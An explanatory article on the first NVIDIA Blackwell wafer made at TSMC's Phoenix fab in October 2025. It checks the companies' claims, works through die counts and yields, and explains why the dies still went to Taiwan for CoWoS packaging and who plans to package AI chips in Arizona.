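# The first US-made NVIDIA Blackwell wafer at TSMC Arizona, October 2025

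## What happened at TSMC's Phoenix plant on 17 October 2025?

On 17 October 2025 NVIDIA and TSMC gathered executives and employees at TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, to celebrate the first US-made wafer of NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips. NVIDIA, based in California, designs most of the processors on which AI companies train and run their models. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) manufactures them, and its most advanced plants are in Taiwan. Both companies presented the wafer as a sign that this production was moving to the United States. The chips on the wafer still needed a further step, advanced packaging, which TSMC then carried out only in Taiwan.

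### Wafers, dies and nodes

A wafer is a disc of silicon 300 mm across, and a factory that makes wafers is called a fab. TSMC's Phoenix site is Fab 21. To make chips, a fab lays a thin film on the wafer, projects a pattern onto it with light, etches material away along the pattern, and repeats the process for the next layer. This takes many hundreds of steps and around three months. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical chips, which a saw cuts into separate pieces called dies. Stray particles or flaws in the pattern ruin some dies, and the proportion that work is called the yield.

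A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology, named after a nominal size, such as 4 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. These numbers no longer measure any real feature of the chip, but a smaller number still means smaller transistors, so more fit in each square millimetre and each uses less power.

NVIDIA owns no chip factories, so it pays TSMC to manufacture the chips it designs, as Apple and AMD do. It announced the Blackwell design in 2024. Blackwell's data-center versions have 208 billion transistors split across two dies, because each die is about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure (a little over 800 square millimetres). The dies sit side by side in one package and work as a single GPU, the type of processor that does most AI computation.

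Accounts of the event differ on which process was used. Peddie, in *First made-in-USA Blackwell rolls out*, gives it as 4NP, the business magazine AZ Big Media gives "a custom TSMC N4P process", and other accounts give 4N. 4NP is correct for the data-center chip, since NVIDIA used that name when it announced Blackwell. N4P is a standard process in TSMC's catalogue. 4N is NVIDIA's name for the custom process used for Hopper, its previous data-center generation, and for the Blackwell gaming cards. All three belong to the 4 nm class, which Phoenix runs, so the difference matters little to the event.

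### The ceremony

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's founder and at the time its chief executive, signed the wafer on stage with Y.L. Wang, a TSMC vice president of operations. NVIDIA's account, *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*, quotes Huang calling the moment historic because "the single most important chip is being manufactured here in the United States", and by "the most advanced fab". He credited President Trump's vision of reindustrialization. Ray Chuang, the head of TSMC Arizona, praised his company for going from arrival in the state to the first US-made Blackwell chip "in just a few short years", and spoke of its three-decade partnership with NVIDIA.

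AZ Big Media reported that Huang called TSMC "a miracle machine" for building the most advanced manufacturing facility in America in just two years. Two years is a generous figure, since TSMC bought the land in 2020 and the fab reached volume production in late 2024.

Four claims in NVIDIA's post need checking: that the wafer was the first Blackwell wafer made in the US, that Blackwell had reached volume production, that the fab was the most advanced, and that the event "onshores the AI technology stack".

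### What was first about it

In April 2025, six months before the ceremony, NVIDIA announced that Blackwell chips "have started production" at TSMC's plants in Phoenix. *Nvidia to mass-produce AI supercomputers in the US* (SiliconANGLE, 14 April 2025) reported the same news and noted that only one processor plant on the site was operating. A wafer takes about three months to process, so production that began in or before April would have yielded finished wafers by the summer. NVIDIA's new claim in October was that the signed wafer represented Blackwell having "reached volume production". The company did not say when it was finished.

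NVIDIA wrote in its post that the wafer "will go through" layering, patterning, etching and dicing before it becomes a chip, but a finished wafer has already been through all of these except dicing. The press office was most likely describing wafers in general.

The wafer was the first of NVIDIA's leading AI chip to come from an American fab, but it was not NVIDIA's first American-made chip. IBM manufactured the NV40, the processor in NVIDIA's GeForce 6800 graphics cards of 2004, at its plant in East Fishkill, New York. Huang called the wafer "the very first time in recent American history", which allows for the NV40 and for the decades in which Intel made the world's leading processors in the United States. He was less careful in another remark from the same visit, when, according to Arizona Technology Council's *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*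 (2025), he spoke of "the very first time in American history".

### How much Blackwell Phoenix has made

David Keller, who runs TSMC's North American business, told the crowd that the Arizona plant would produce thousands of Blackwell chips. When asked how many chips Arizona would make, Huang answered, "We've ordered in the millions." The two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand, and neither man gave a time period.

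A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 dies of Blackwell's size, enough for 30 data-center GPUs if every die works. At that rate, 3,000 GPUs would take about 100 wafers, which is a trial run, and a million would take more than 33,000. TSMC planned for 20,000 wafers a month when it announced the first Phoenix fab in 2020, so two or three million GPUs would occupy a large share of the fab for a year or more.

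NVIDIA has to share that capacity. In a statement that the U.S. Department of Commerce published in spring 2025, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, called Apple "TSMC Arizona's first and largest customer". Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), though Apple's chips are far smaller than NVIDIA's. AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm are also customers, according to the Associated Press's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026).

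NVIDIA and TSMC appear never to have published a count of Arizona's Blackwell wafers or a yield for them. Published accounts are more general. In a 2026 post, NVIDIA repeated that the Phoenix factory was making Blackwell wafers "in volume". Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that the first fab was still increasing its 4 nm output and was contributing to TSMC's profits. The City of Phoenix, in *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, described the fab's yields on N4, TSMC's 4 nm process, as comparable to those in Taiwan.

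The statement about yields covers the whole fab, so it is weaker evidence about Blackwell than it may seem. Two fabs can have comparable yields on small chips but not on the largest ones. In the simplest model of yield, the share of good dies is e<sup>−AD</sup>, where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. Suppose one fab has 0.08 defects per square centimetre and another has 0.10 (invented but plausible figures). Their yields would be 92% and 90% for a phone chip of one square centimetre, but 53% and 45% for a die of eight square centimetres. NVIDIA recovers some of this loss by selling dies with a few faulty sections switched off.

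NVIDIA also did not disclose which version of Blackwell was on the signed wafer. The company sells several, from single-die gaming cards to data-center parts. At the ceremony, Huang talked about systems that connect 72 Blackwell GPUs with 36 of NVIDIA's Grace CPUs, which suggests, but does not prove, that the wafer held a data-center version. Nine months later, Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, relayed a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that TSMC had just made some of the first GB300 GPUs in Phoenix. GB300 is a board with one Grace CPU and two GPUs of the improved Blackwell Ultra type, so the newspaper presumably meant the dies for those GPUs. If the report is right, the October 2025 wafer probably carried an earlier version, but the report is second-hand and NVIDIA has still not disclosed the version. In July 2026 the chips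 were still being flown to Taiwan for packaging.

### The most advanced fab

If Huang meant TSMC's most advanced fab, he was wrong. Phoenix was producing on N4 in October 2025. In Taiwan, TSMC had been making 3 nm chips in volume since the end of 2022 and was starting volume production at 2 nm that quarter. NVIDIA's post lists two-, three- and four-nanometer chips and A16, a node beyond 2 nm, as technologies that TSMC Arizona "will produce", but only the four-nanometer chips were in production there.

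He had a stronger case if he meant the most advanced fab in the United States, but Intel had a competing claim. That same month, Intel announced that its new fab in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, was operational with 18A, a 2 nm-class process. However, TSMC's fab had been shipping in volume for a year, while Intel's was only starting.

The dates below for Phoenix are those that GeekRadar collected from TSMC in December 2026.

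| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| N4 (4 nm) | 2022 | late 2024 |
| N3 (3 nm) | end of 2022 | second half of 2027 (target) |
| N2 (2 nm) | last quarter of 2025 | by the end of the decade (target) |

Phoenix was thus about two years behind on N4 and will be nearly five years behind on N3, if TSMC meets its target. The 3 nm building has been complete since 2025. According to Chen, TSMC was to start moving equipment into it in the last quarter of 2026, and must then bring the line to a steady yield and let customers test their designs on it. The delay may be shorter for 2 nm, because Saleem says TSMC plans N2 and A16 in Arizona for 2028, though the company's public target is less specific. TSMC also plans to bring A14, the node after those, to Phoenix but has not given a year.

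The lag matters to NVIDIA because Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, uses a 3 nm process. TSMC therefore cannot make Rubin GPU dies in Phoenix before the second half of 2027, and until then the plant can supply NVIDIA only with the older Blackwell generation.

### NVIDIA's plan of April 2025

The claim that the event "onshores the AI technology stack" is the hardest of the four to defend. NVIDIA's post about the ceremony mentions neither packaging nor Taiwan, so a reader who knew nothing else would conclude that a wafer needs only dicing to become a finished AI chip. Huang used the future tense when he described the supply chain to reporters: "The entire supply chain necessary will be built in the United States."

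NVIDIA had been more forthcoming in April. It announced then that it was working with partners to produce AI supercomputers "entirely in the U.S." for the first time, and that it had commissioned more than a million square feet of manufacturing space. The plan had these parts:

- TSMC would make Blackwell chips in Phoenix.
- Amkor and SPIL, two companies that package and test chips for others, would do that work in Arizona.
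- Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Dallas, both Taiwanese electronics manufacturers, would build the supercomputers, with mass production to ramp up in 12 to 15 months.
- Within four years the partners would produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States.

NVIDIA also promised to design and run the plants with its own robotics and simulation software. It forecast hundreds of thousands of jobs over the coming decades.

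NVIDIA announced that it and its partners would produce goods worth up to $500 billion, which is mostly money that NVIDIA's customers will pay. The plants cost far less, and NVIDIA's partners own them. Some later reports were less precise. AZ Big Media reported that NVIDIA plans to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, and the Arizona Technology Council reported that NVIDIA will invest that sum in the United States.

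The $500 billion target is also less demanding than it sounds. Huang said in July 2026 that one GB300 rack costs $4 million, so $500 billion would buy 125,000 racks. Foxconn expected its American hub to be capable of making 2,000 AI server racks a week in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Foxconn expects Q1 AI server rack shipments to grow at rapid pace* (2026). At that rate, the hub would need a little over a year to make 125,000, though Foxconn's figure is for capacity and was not tied to NVIDIA or to Houston. Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, expected about $100 billion of US revenue in 2026, which would cover 25,000 racks at Huang's price, about a quarter of the hub's annual capacity. But much of a rack's value lies in memory from South Korea and in chips that TSMC packaged in Taiwan. The April announcement does not make clear whether NVIDIA counts the full price of a rack assembled in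 Texas. If it does, it can reach $500 billion with much of the work still done abroad.

### The Texas server plants

Wistron's plant opened on 21 July 2026, in Fort Worth rather than Dallas, about a week after NVIDIA's window of 12 to 15 months had closed. GB300 boards were already in mass production there by then, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia supplier Wistron opens $700m Texas factory to build Grace Blackwell superchips*. According to NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth*, the plant covers 324,000 square feet and is part of a $700 million investment that had created over 500 jobs, with 1,000 planned by the end of the year. One production cell makes the GB300 board, and another will make the equivalent for Vera Rubin, the generation that pairs Rubin GPUs with a new CPU. Wistron aimed to reach tens of thousands of boards a month during 2026.

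The record on Foxconn's Houston factory is less clear. Foxconn announced in October 2025 that the factory would be among the first to use humanoid robots running NVIDIA's software, Lee (2025) reported for Reuters in *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant*. In March 2026 Foxconn put another $295 million into its Houston-based subsidiary without giving a purpose. In *Foxconn injects new funds into U.S. unit, said to be AI-server related*, Chung and Huang (2026) cited an industry source who said the money was for AI servers. A Foxconn engineer said the company would place "fewer than 10" robots on a server line in mid-April to help assemble GB300 servers, Tuddenham and Sahota (2026) reported in *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*.

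Foxconn had a GB300 line in Houston by the spring of 2026, or was about to, but how much it produced is unclear. Lee (2026), in *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant*, calls Fort Worth the first American mass-production plant among the contract manufacturers that design and build servers for NVIDIA, which implies that Houston had not reached mass production by July. The comparison may not be exact, because Fort Worth makes boards and Houston makes whole servers. In one of its 2026 posts, NVIDIA still described both plants as "planned". By December, NVIDIA also had plans for Foxconn to build modular data centers in Houston, with Vera Rubin computers installed and tested before they leave the factory, according to Yicai's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元，预计2027年初交付* (2026). NVIDIA expects the first in early 2027 and says that a customer with a prepared site could have one running within 14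 days of delivery.

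## Why did the chips still have to go to Taiwan?

The dies on a Blackwell wafer leaving the Phoenix fab had no memory beside them, and their contacts were far too small for a circuit board. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs get their memory and usable contacts through CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), TSMC's advanced packaging process. TSMC had no CoWoS line outside Taiwan. Reuters had reported this in December 2024, while NVIDIA and TSMC were still negotiating over production in Arizona, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly in Talks with TSMC to Produce Blackwell in Arizona* (2024).

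### From wafer to GPU

First, a machine presses fine needles onto the contacts of each die and runs test patterns, so that nobody wastes expensive memory on a defective die. A saw then cuts the wafer into individual dies. For the Arizona wafers, both steps probably took place in Taiwan. TrendForce (2025), citing the newspaper Liberty Times, reported in December that TSMC still had to ship the wafers there for assembly and testing.

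The packaging line then places two compute dies beside eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). I-Connect007's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Chips Made in Arizona Still Head to Taiwan* (2025) gives this layout for the B100, B200 and GB200. Each stack consists of memory dies connected by vertical wires, and Blackwell uses a type called HBM3E. These ten parts sit on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that carries signals between them. The interposer sits on a substrate, a larger board with coarser wiring that spaces the contacts widely enough for a server board. After a final test, the package is a working GPU, and a server maker mounts it on a board with a CPU.

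The table shows where companies did most of this work in October 2025.

| Step or input | Main location |
|---|---|
| Compute dies | Taiwan, and now Phoenix |
| HBM3E stacks | South Korea (SK hynix); Taiwan and Japan (Micron) |
| Interposer and bonding of dies to it | Taiwan (TSMC) |
| Substrate | Japan (Ibiden) and Taiwan (Unimicron) |
| Mounting on the substrate | Taiwan (TSMC and SPIL) |
| Final test | Taiwan (mainly King Yuan Electronics) |
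| Server assembly | Taiwan, with further plants in Mexico and elsewhere |

A CoWoS line in Arizona would still have needed imported memory and substrates. Micron and SK hynix are building HBM packaging plants in the United States, and Micron is also building plants for the memory dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*.

### Why ordinary packaging is too coarse

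In an ordinary package, the die sits directly on the substrate and the memory chips sit elsewhere on the circuit board, but HBM has too many wires for that layout. AnandTech's *TSMC Preps 6x Reticle Size Super Carrier Interposer for Extreme SiP Processors* gives 12,288 data lines for twelve stacks, or 1,024 per stack, so Blackwell's eight stacks have 8,192. Each line carries about 8 gigabits per second, so together they carry roughly 8 terabytes per second.

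Wires on an ordinary substrate are around 10 micrometres wide, with gaps of about the same size, so 50 of them fit into a millimetre on one layer. An HBM stack is about 11 mm wide, so one layer could carry some 550 wires out from under it. That is about half of what the data lines alone require, and the stack also needs power, ground and control lines. Extra layers provide only limited help, because every wire must also reach a contact on the die, and contacts on an ordinary package are about 130 micrometres apart. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a paper by Hu, Liang and other TSMC engineers, reports a spacing of 30 to 60 micrometres for CoWoS. At 40 micrometres, about ten times as many contacts fit into the same area as on an ordinary package.

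The link between the two compute dies is even more demanding. NVIDIA lists its bandwidth as 10 terabytes per second, all of which has to cross a single edge about 3 cm long.

Graphics cards avoid the problem by using fewer, faster wires. The RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell workstation card, has a single compute die and 512 data lines to its memory, each running at 28 gigabits per second. That gives 1.8 terabytes per second, less than a quarter of the data-center figure, and ordinary packaging can handle it. I-Connect007 lists this card and most RTX gaming cards among the products that companies could manufacture entirely in the United States. Companies could do the packaging there, but the memory chips would still come mostly from Asia. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is reportedly in talks with Nvidia to make Blackwell GPUs* also pointed out that nobody was producing graphics cards in America, so there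 was little reason to try.

### Silicon bridges

The original form of the process, CoWoS-S, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. A fab can print very fine wires on silicon, but one exposure covers only about 830 square millimetres, or one "reticle", which is also the limit on the size of a die. TSMC has to stitch several exposures together to make a larger interposer. Hu and colleagues describe interposers of about 2,500 square millimetres made with four masks. They explain that going much further is hard because more exposures slow production, the patterns must align where they meet, fewer interposers fit on a wafer, and one defect can spoil a very large piece. TSMC's *CoWoS®* puts the limit for CoWoS-S at 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres.

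Blackwell comes very close to that. Two dies of 800 square millimetres and eight memory stacks of about 110 each cover nearly 2,500 before any gaps between them. NVIDIA's leading versions therefore use CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges replace the single large piece. Hu and colleagues describe the process in this order:

1. TSMC forms copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer. They will carry power and signals straight up through the interposer.
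2. It places silicon bridges among the posts, using only bridges that have passed a test.
3. It fills the gaps with a moulding compound, polishes the surface flat and adds a layer of copper wiring.
4. It bonds the compute dies and HBM stacks on top, so that a bridge lies beneath the edges of each pair of neighbours that must communicate.
5. It seals the assembly, adds wiring and solder bumps underneath, and mounts each finished module on a substrate.

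The finest wires on the bridges are 0.8 micrometres wide with gaps of the same size, so 625 fit in a millimetre, over twelve times the density of the ordinary substrate described above. The rest of the interposer needs only coarse wiring, so a moulded compound is good enough. Because each bridge is small, a defect ruins one bridge rather than a whole interposer.

Hu and colleagues built a test package with three logic dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges on an interposer of 43 by 58 mm. Heating can crack the joints between silicon and substrate because the two expand at different rates. The team cycled the package 1,500 times between −40 °C and 125 °C and found no significant change in electrical resistance. TSMC has made CoWoS-L in volume since 2024, starting with interposers the size of 3.5 reticles.

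Some smaller data-center versions of Blackwell, the B200A and B300A, use CoWoS-S, according to Tom's Hardware. They would have had to go to Taiwan as well.

### How many GPUs one wafer gives

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

dies ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second takes away the incomplete dies around the rim. With d = 300 mm and an assumed S of 800 mm², the terms are 88.4 and 23.6, which leaves 64 candidates and at most 32 two-die GPUs. The real dies are slightly larger and fabs leave a narrow margin unused at the edge, so the true count is probably nearer 60.

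Assuming 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield for dies this large is e<sup>−0.8</sup>, or 45%. About 29 of the 64 dies would then be free of defects, enough for 14 GPUs.

Testing has to come before packaging. With the same numbers, if TSMC joined untested dies at random, both would be good in only 20% of pairs, and a wafer would give six GPUs.

NVIDIA can get more than 14 GPUs from the wafer by salvaging partly faulty dies. On the same assumptions, another 36% of dies have exactly one defect. If NVIDIA could salvage all of these, the wafer would yield about 52 usable dies, enough for 26 GPUs. Some defects will hit circuits the chip needs, so the real figure should be between 14 and 26 GPUs.

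TSMC's CoWoS packaging now yields more than 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). At that rate, TSMC loses about one GPU for every three or four Phoenix wafers if each wafer gives 14 GPUs. Each failure is expensive because it can ruin two good dies and eight memory stacks.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the packaging Phoenix would need. An interposer of 3.5 reticles covers about 2,900 square millimetres, so only about 12 fit on a 300 mm carrier wafer, or a few more with a careful layout. Each Phoenix wafer of Blackwell dies therefore needs one or two CoWoS wafers. TSMC first planned for Phoenix to make 20,000 wafers a month. If all of them were used for Blackwell, packaging the dies would take about 20,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month.

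### CoWoS capacity in late 2026

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, and estimates for the end of 2026 have risen by about half since mid-2025, when DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, projected 88,000 wafers a month. By June 2026 institutional investors expected 120,000 to 140,000 from TSMC, plus 50,000 to 60,000 of new capacity from its packaging partners, as TrendForce (2026) reported from Taiwan's Economic Daily News. *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), AsiaAI.FYI's AI-drafted summary of Taiwanese reporting, gives a figure of 130,000, doubling to 260,000 by 2028. In *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, Chen (2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 for 2027.

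Most of the new capacity is in southern Taiwan. In Tainan, TSMC converted a former LCD factory into a packaging plant called AP8. The plant should pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026 if Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) is right. TSMC decided to add a second CoWoS plant there, according to TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026). In July, Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reported that mass production had begun at the first plant of another packaging site, in nearby Chiayi County. As of December 2025, however, TSMC had assigned the early phases in Chiayi mainly to packaging methods other than CoWoS, including a line for Apple.

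All this building had not ended the shortage. In July 2026 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). The investors quoted in June had expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year, but CoWoS was still in short supply in September, with NVIDIA and Apple dominating TSMC's advanced production and packaging (Chen, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026). In late October TSMC was considering a price rise of up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, but had not confirmed it.

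As of December 2026, there was no public report of anyone packaging an Arizona-made data-center Blackwell in the United States. The most direct evidence dates from July. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported early that month that crucial packaging steps remained offshore, and the GB300 dies Saleem described three weeks later were also bound for Taiwan. Amkor's Arizona plant was not due to open before 2027.

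### Was the milestone only symbolic?

The best-known criticism of the detour comes from Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware, who wrote in October 2025 that sending the dies back to Taiwan made them more expensive and removed much of the strategic and political advantage of making them in Arizona, "leaving only the symbolic part". He had given the usual reply in an earlier article on the Arizona talks, where he granted that shipping would add costs but expected no significant logistics problem, because most AI servers were assembled in Taiwan anyway.

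He was right that freight matters little. A wafer weighs about 130 grams, and a standard carrier holds 25 of them. At 14 GPUs per wafer, one carrier holds the dies for 350 GPUs, enough for nearly five of the $4 million racks that Huang described. Even a $1,000 flight would add about $3 per GPU. A few days in transit also add little to a process that takes three months.

The part of the argument about servers is now less convincing than the rest. Now that Wistron builds GB300 boards in Fort Worth, a die made in Phoenix for one of those boards has to cross the Pacific twice.

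Shipping wafers to Taiwan is cheap, but critics are right that relying on packaging there leaves the supply of chips at risk. An earthquake or a blockade that closed TSMC's packaging plants in October 2025 would have stopped production of data-center Blackwell GPUs, however many wafers Phoenix had finished. Phoenix wafers also need the same CoWoS packaging lines as wafers made in Taiwan, so as long as packaging limits output more than wafer supply does, extra wafers from Arizona do not lead to extra GPUs.

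The Arizona wafer was more than symbolic. Phoenix already had a leading-edge fab that could make Blackwell's very large dies. It still lacked a packaging plant, but one costs far less than a leading-edge fab and takes less time to bring into production.

### Could Intel package them instead?

The United States did have advanced packaging in October 2025. Intel was doing it in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, with a method called EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge). EMIB is similar enough to CoWoS-L that AnandTech headlined an older article *TSMC’s Version of EMIB is ‘LSI’*. Both methods join dies with small silicon bridges, but Intel embeds its bridges in the substrate and needs no interposer. This also avoids an interposer's size limits, as Zafar explains in *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Could Hand Intel a Lifeline*.

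Intel can package dies from TSMC, as it did several years ago when it combined them with HBM in its own Ponte Vecchio GPU. But NVIDIA laid out the contacts on Blackwell's dies for TSMC's package. To use Intel's packaging, it would have to redesign the product and qualify it again, which Tom's Hardware expected to raise costs. With Rubin already succeeding Blackwell, NVIDIA has little reason to spend that money on the older chip.

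EMIB is a more serious option for later chips. The current version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. Google reportedly picked it over CoWoS-L for its next AI processor (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). Microsoft announced in November 2026 that it would use EMIB-T for its own Azure chips (TechPowerUp, *Microsoft to Use Intel's EMIB Advanced Packaging Technology*). In December Intel said it had started the first batches of a package about 120 mm on each side and had validated HBM from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for it. *Intel's 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (GeekRadar, 2026) cautions that Intel must still assemble such packages reliably and in sufficient numbers.

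On the July call, Wei welcomed the competition. If Intel relieves the packaging shortage, TSMC can sell more wafers, which make up most of its business.

NVIDIA's own plans are less certain, because the reports come from supply-chain sources and bank analysts. UBS suggested that a four-die version of Rubin could use EMIB-T, according to Zafar. HotHardware's *Intel Reportedly Wins Slice Of NVIDIA's 2028 GPU Chip Packaging* reports that Intel could also do up to 25% of the final packaging for Feynman, the generation NVIDIA plans for 2028, while TSMC would make the main compute die. TrendForce's *EMIB Challenges Test Intel amid Buzz of NVIDIA Considering 14A/18A* (2026) reports that NVIDIA was considering Intel only for simpler, lower-risk chips, because Intel might fall short on yield or capacity. Feynman will be harder to package, since NVIDIA plans to stack its GPU dies, as Huang confirmed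 in heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*. Intel may therefore package some of NVIDIA's GPUs in 2028, but it is very unlikely to package the Blackwell dies from Phoenix.

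## Who will package AI chips in Arizona, and when?

Amkor, an American company that packages and tests chips for others, will probably be the first to package AI chips in Arizona. It is building a plant in Peoria, a suburb northwest of Phoenix, and aims to start production there in early 2028. TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona. In April 2025, NVIDIA named two packaging companies for Arizona, Amkor and SPIL. SPIL's owner, Taiwan's ASE, was still evaluating its American investment in June 2026.

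### Amkor's plan, from $2 billion to $12 billion

Amkor has announced its Arizona campus three times, and each version cost more than the last.

| Announced | Planned investment | Cleanroom area | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | about $2 billion | about 46,000 m² | within two to three years |
| October 2025 | $7 billion | about 70,000 m² in two phases | first plant in early 2028 |
| September 2026 | about $12 billion | 33,000 m² in phase 1, 60,000 m² in phase 2 | phase 1 in 2028; phase 2 building finished by the end of 2029 |

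Amkor changed what counts as a phase between the two announcements in the last two rows, as The Next Web's *Amkor is taking its Arizona chip packaging campus to $12bn* (2026) notes. The September announcement added about a third to the 70,000 square metres Amkor had already promised in October 2025. The article describes the campus as roughly tripling in size, which is true only in comparison with the new phase 1.

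Amkor's budget has grown faster than its planned cleanroom area, from about $43,000 per square metre in the 2023 plan to $100,000 in the 2025 plan and $129,000 in the 2026 plan. Either construction has become more expensive or Amkor now intends to install more expensive machines, or probably both.

In August 2025 the Peoria city council let Amkor swap its original 56 acres for 104 acres elsewhere in the city. In May 2026 Amkor secured another 67 acres next to the new site (Amkor, 2026). The first plant will open at least a year later than Amkor first planned.

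### What stands in Peoria

Amkor broke ground on its Arizona packaging campus on 6 October 2025, eleven days before the ceremony at TSMC's fab (Amkor, 2025). It expected to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. It called the campus the first high-volume advanced packaging facility in the United States, although Intel already had one in New Mexico. By September 2026, Amkor had narrowed the claim to the first such site run by a company that packages chips for others (Amkor, 2026).

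In April 2026 Kevin Engel, Amkor's chief executive, told analysts that the foundations were nearly done and that steel would follow, according to MarketBeat's *Amkor Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He expected to complete phase 1 "in 2027", and his finance chief, Megan Faust, spoke of production "in 2028". Neither repeated the more specific dates given the previous October, mid-2027 and early 2028. They may only have been using shorthand, but the broader dates would allow for a delay of some months.

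Before the finished building can produce GPUs, Amkor has to install and tune the machines, and then each customer has to qualify the plant by testing sample packages until it is satisfied that they are reliable. Amkor warns in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), that qualification may take several months and that customers require it for a new plant even when Amkor already does the same work elsewhere.

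Amkor's newest plant, in Vietnam, suggests how quickly production in Arizona might grow. The Vietnam plant began delivering advanced packages in the third quarter of 2024, and in early 2026 Amkor still described it as being in the early stages of high-volume manufacturing. Faust forecasts a similar pace for Arizona, with modest revenue in 2028, growth through 2029 and the full effect in 2030. "Early 2028" therefore refers to the first packages, and large volumes should come a year or two later.

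Amkor expects to begin building phase 2 in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029. If equipping it takes as long as Amkor has allowed for phase 1, production would start in the second half of 2030.

### Who pays for it

The best-known public contribution is a grant of up to $407 million under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. The Commerce Department made the award final in December 2024. *Kelly Announces Finalized $407 Million CHIPS and Science Act Award to Amkor*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, described the project as a $2 billion investment. The full grant would have covered about a fifth of that amount, but it covers only about 3% of $12 billion. Amkor must reach construction milestones to receive the money, and it had received none when it filed its annual report in early 2026.

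The Next Web lists the project's sources of funds as the grant, NVIDIA's prepayment and Amkor's own capital. It omits the federal tax credit for chip factories, which Amkor named at the groundbreaking as a source of support. The credit is worth 35% of qualifying investment, so for a project this size it could be several times larger than the grant.

Amkor is small for such a project and still has to find most of the money. Its sales in 2025 were $6.7 billion and its operating margin was 7%. Its market value in September 2026 was around $12.6 billion, about what the campus will cost. Its long-term debt roughly doubled to $2.33 billion in the first half of 2026. Faust expected the cost of preparing the Arizona plant to reduce the operating margin by one to two percentage points in 2027, before the plant earns anything.

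Amkor had planned capital spending of $2.5 billion to $3 billion for 2026, about two-thirds of it on buildings, including phase 1. It lowered that forecast in October, according to IT-Times' *Amkor Technology im Fokus* (2026). The cut does not necessarily mean a delay in Peoria, because the budget also pays for buildings and machines in Asia.

### What the customers have signed

In 2023, Amkor named Apple as the first and largest customer of its Arizona plant. At the groundbreaking, Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said the plant would package and test the Apple chips that TSMC makes in Phoenix. Apple already accounted for 29.8% of Amkor's sales in 2025.

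TSMC's commitment to packaging in Arizona has grown firmer. In October 2024 Amkor and TSMC (2024) signed a memorandum of understanding under which TSMC would hire Amkor to package and test chips in Peoria, mainly for customers of the Phoenix fab. The companies had not yet chosen the packaging methods, but gave CoWoS and InFO (Integrated Fan-Out) as examples. Data-center Blackwell needs CoWoS. In InFO, TSMC surrounds a die with moulding compound and runs fine wiring from the die out across the compound, so that the contacts can spread over an area larger than the die. InFO suits phone processors, and TSMC has used it for Apple's since 2016.

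In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor (2026) followed this with a 10-year agreement, which they described as a framework for TSMC to buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. The announcement gives no volumes and, unlike the one in 2024, does not mention CoWoS or InFO, so it is not public evidence that TSMC has ordered AI chip packaging from Amkor.

The next month, Amkor (2026) announced a multiyear, $1.5 billion agreement with NVIDIA for packaging and development. NVIDIA will make a prepayment to support Amkor's expansion in the United States.

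A prepayment of this kind is much like a loan that the supplier repays in packaging services. The supplier receives the cash before doing the work, records it as a liability, and usually deducts part of it from each later bill until none is left.

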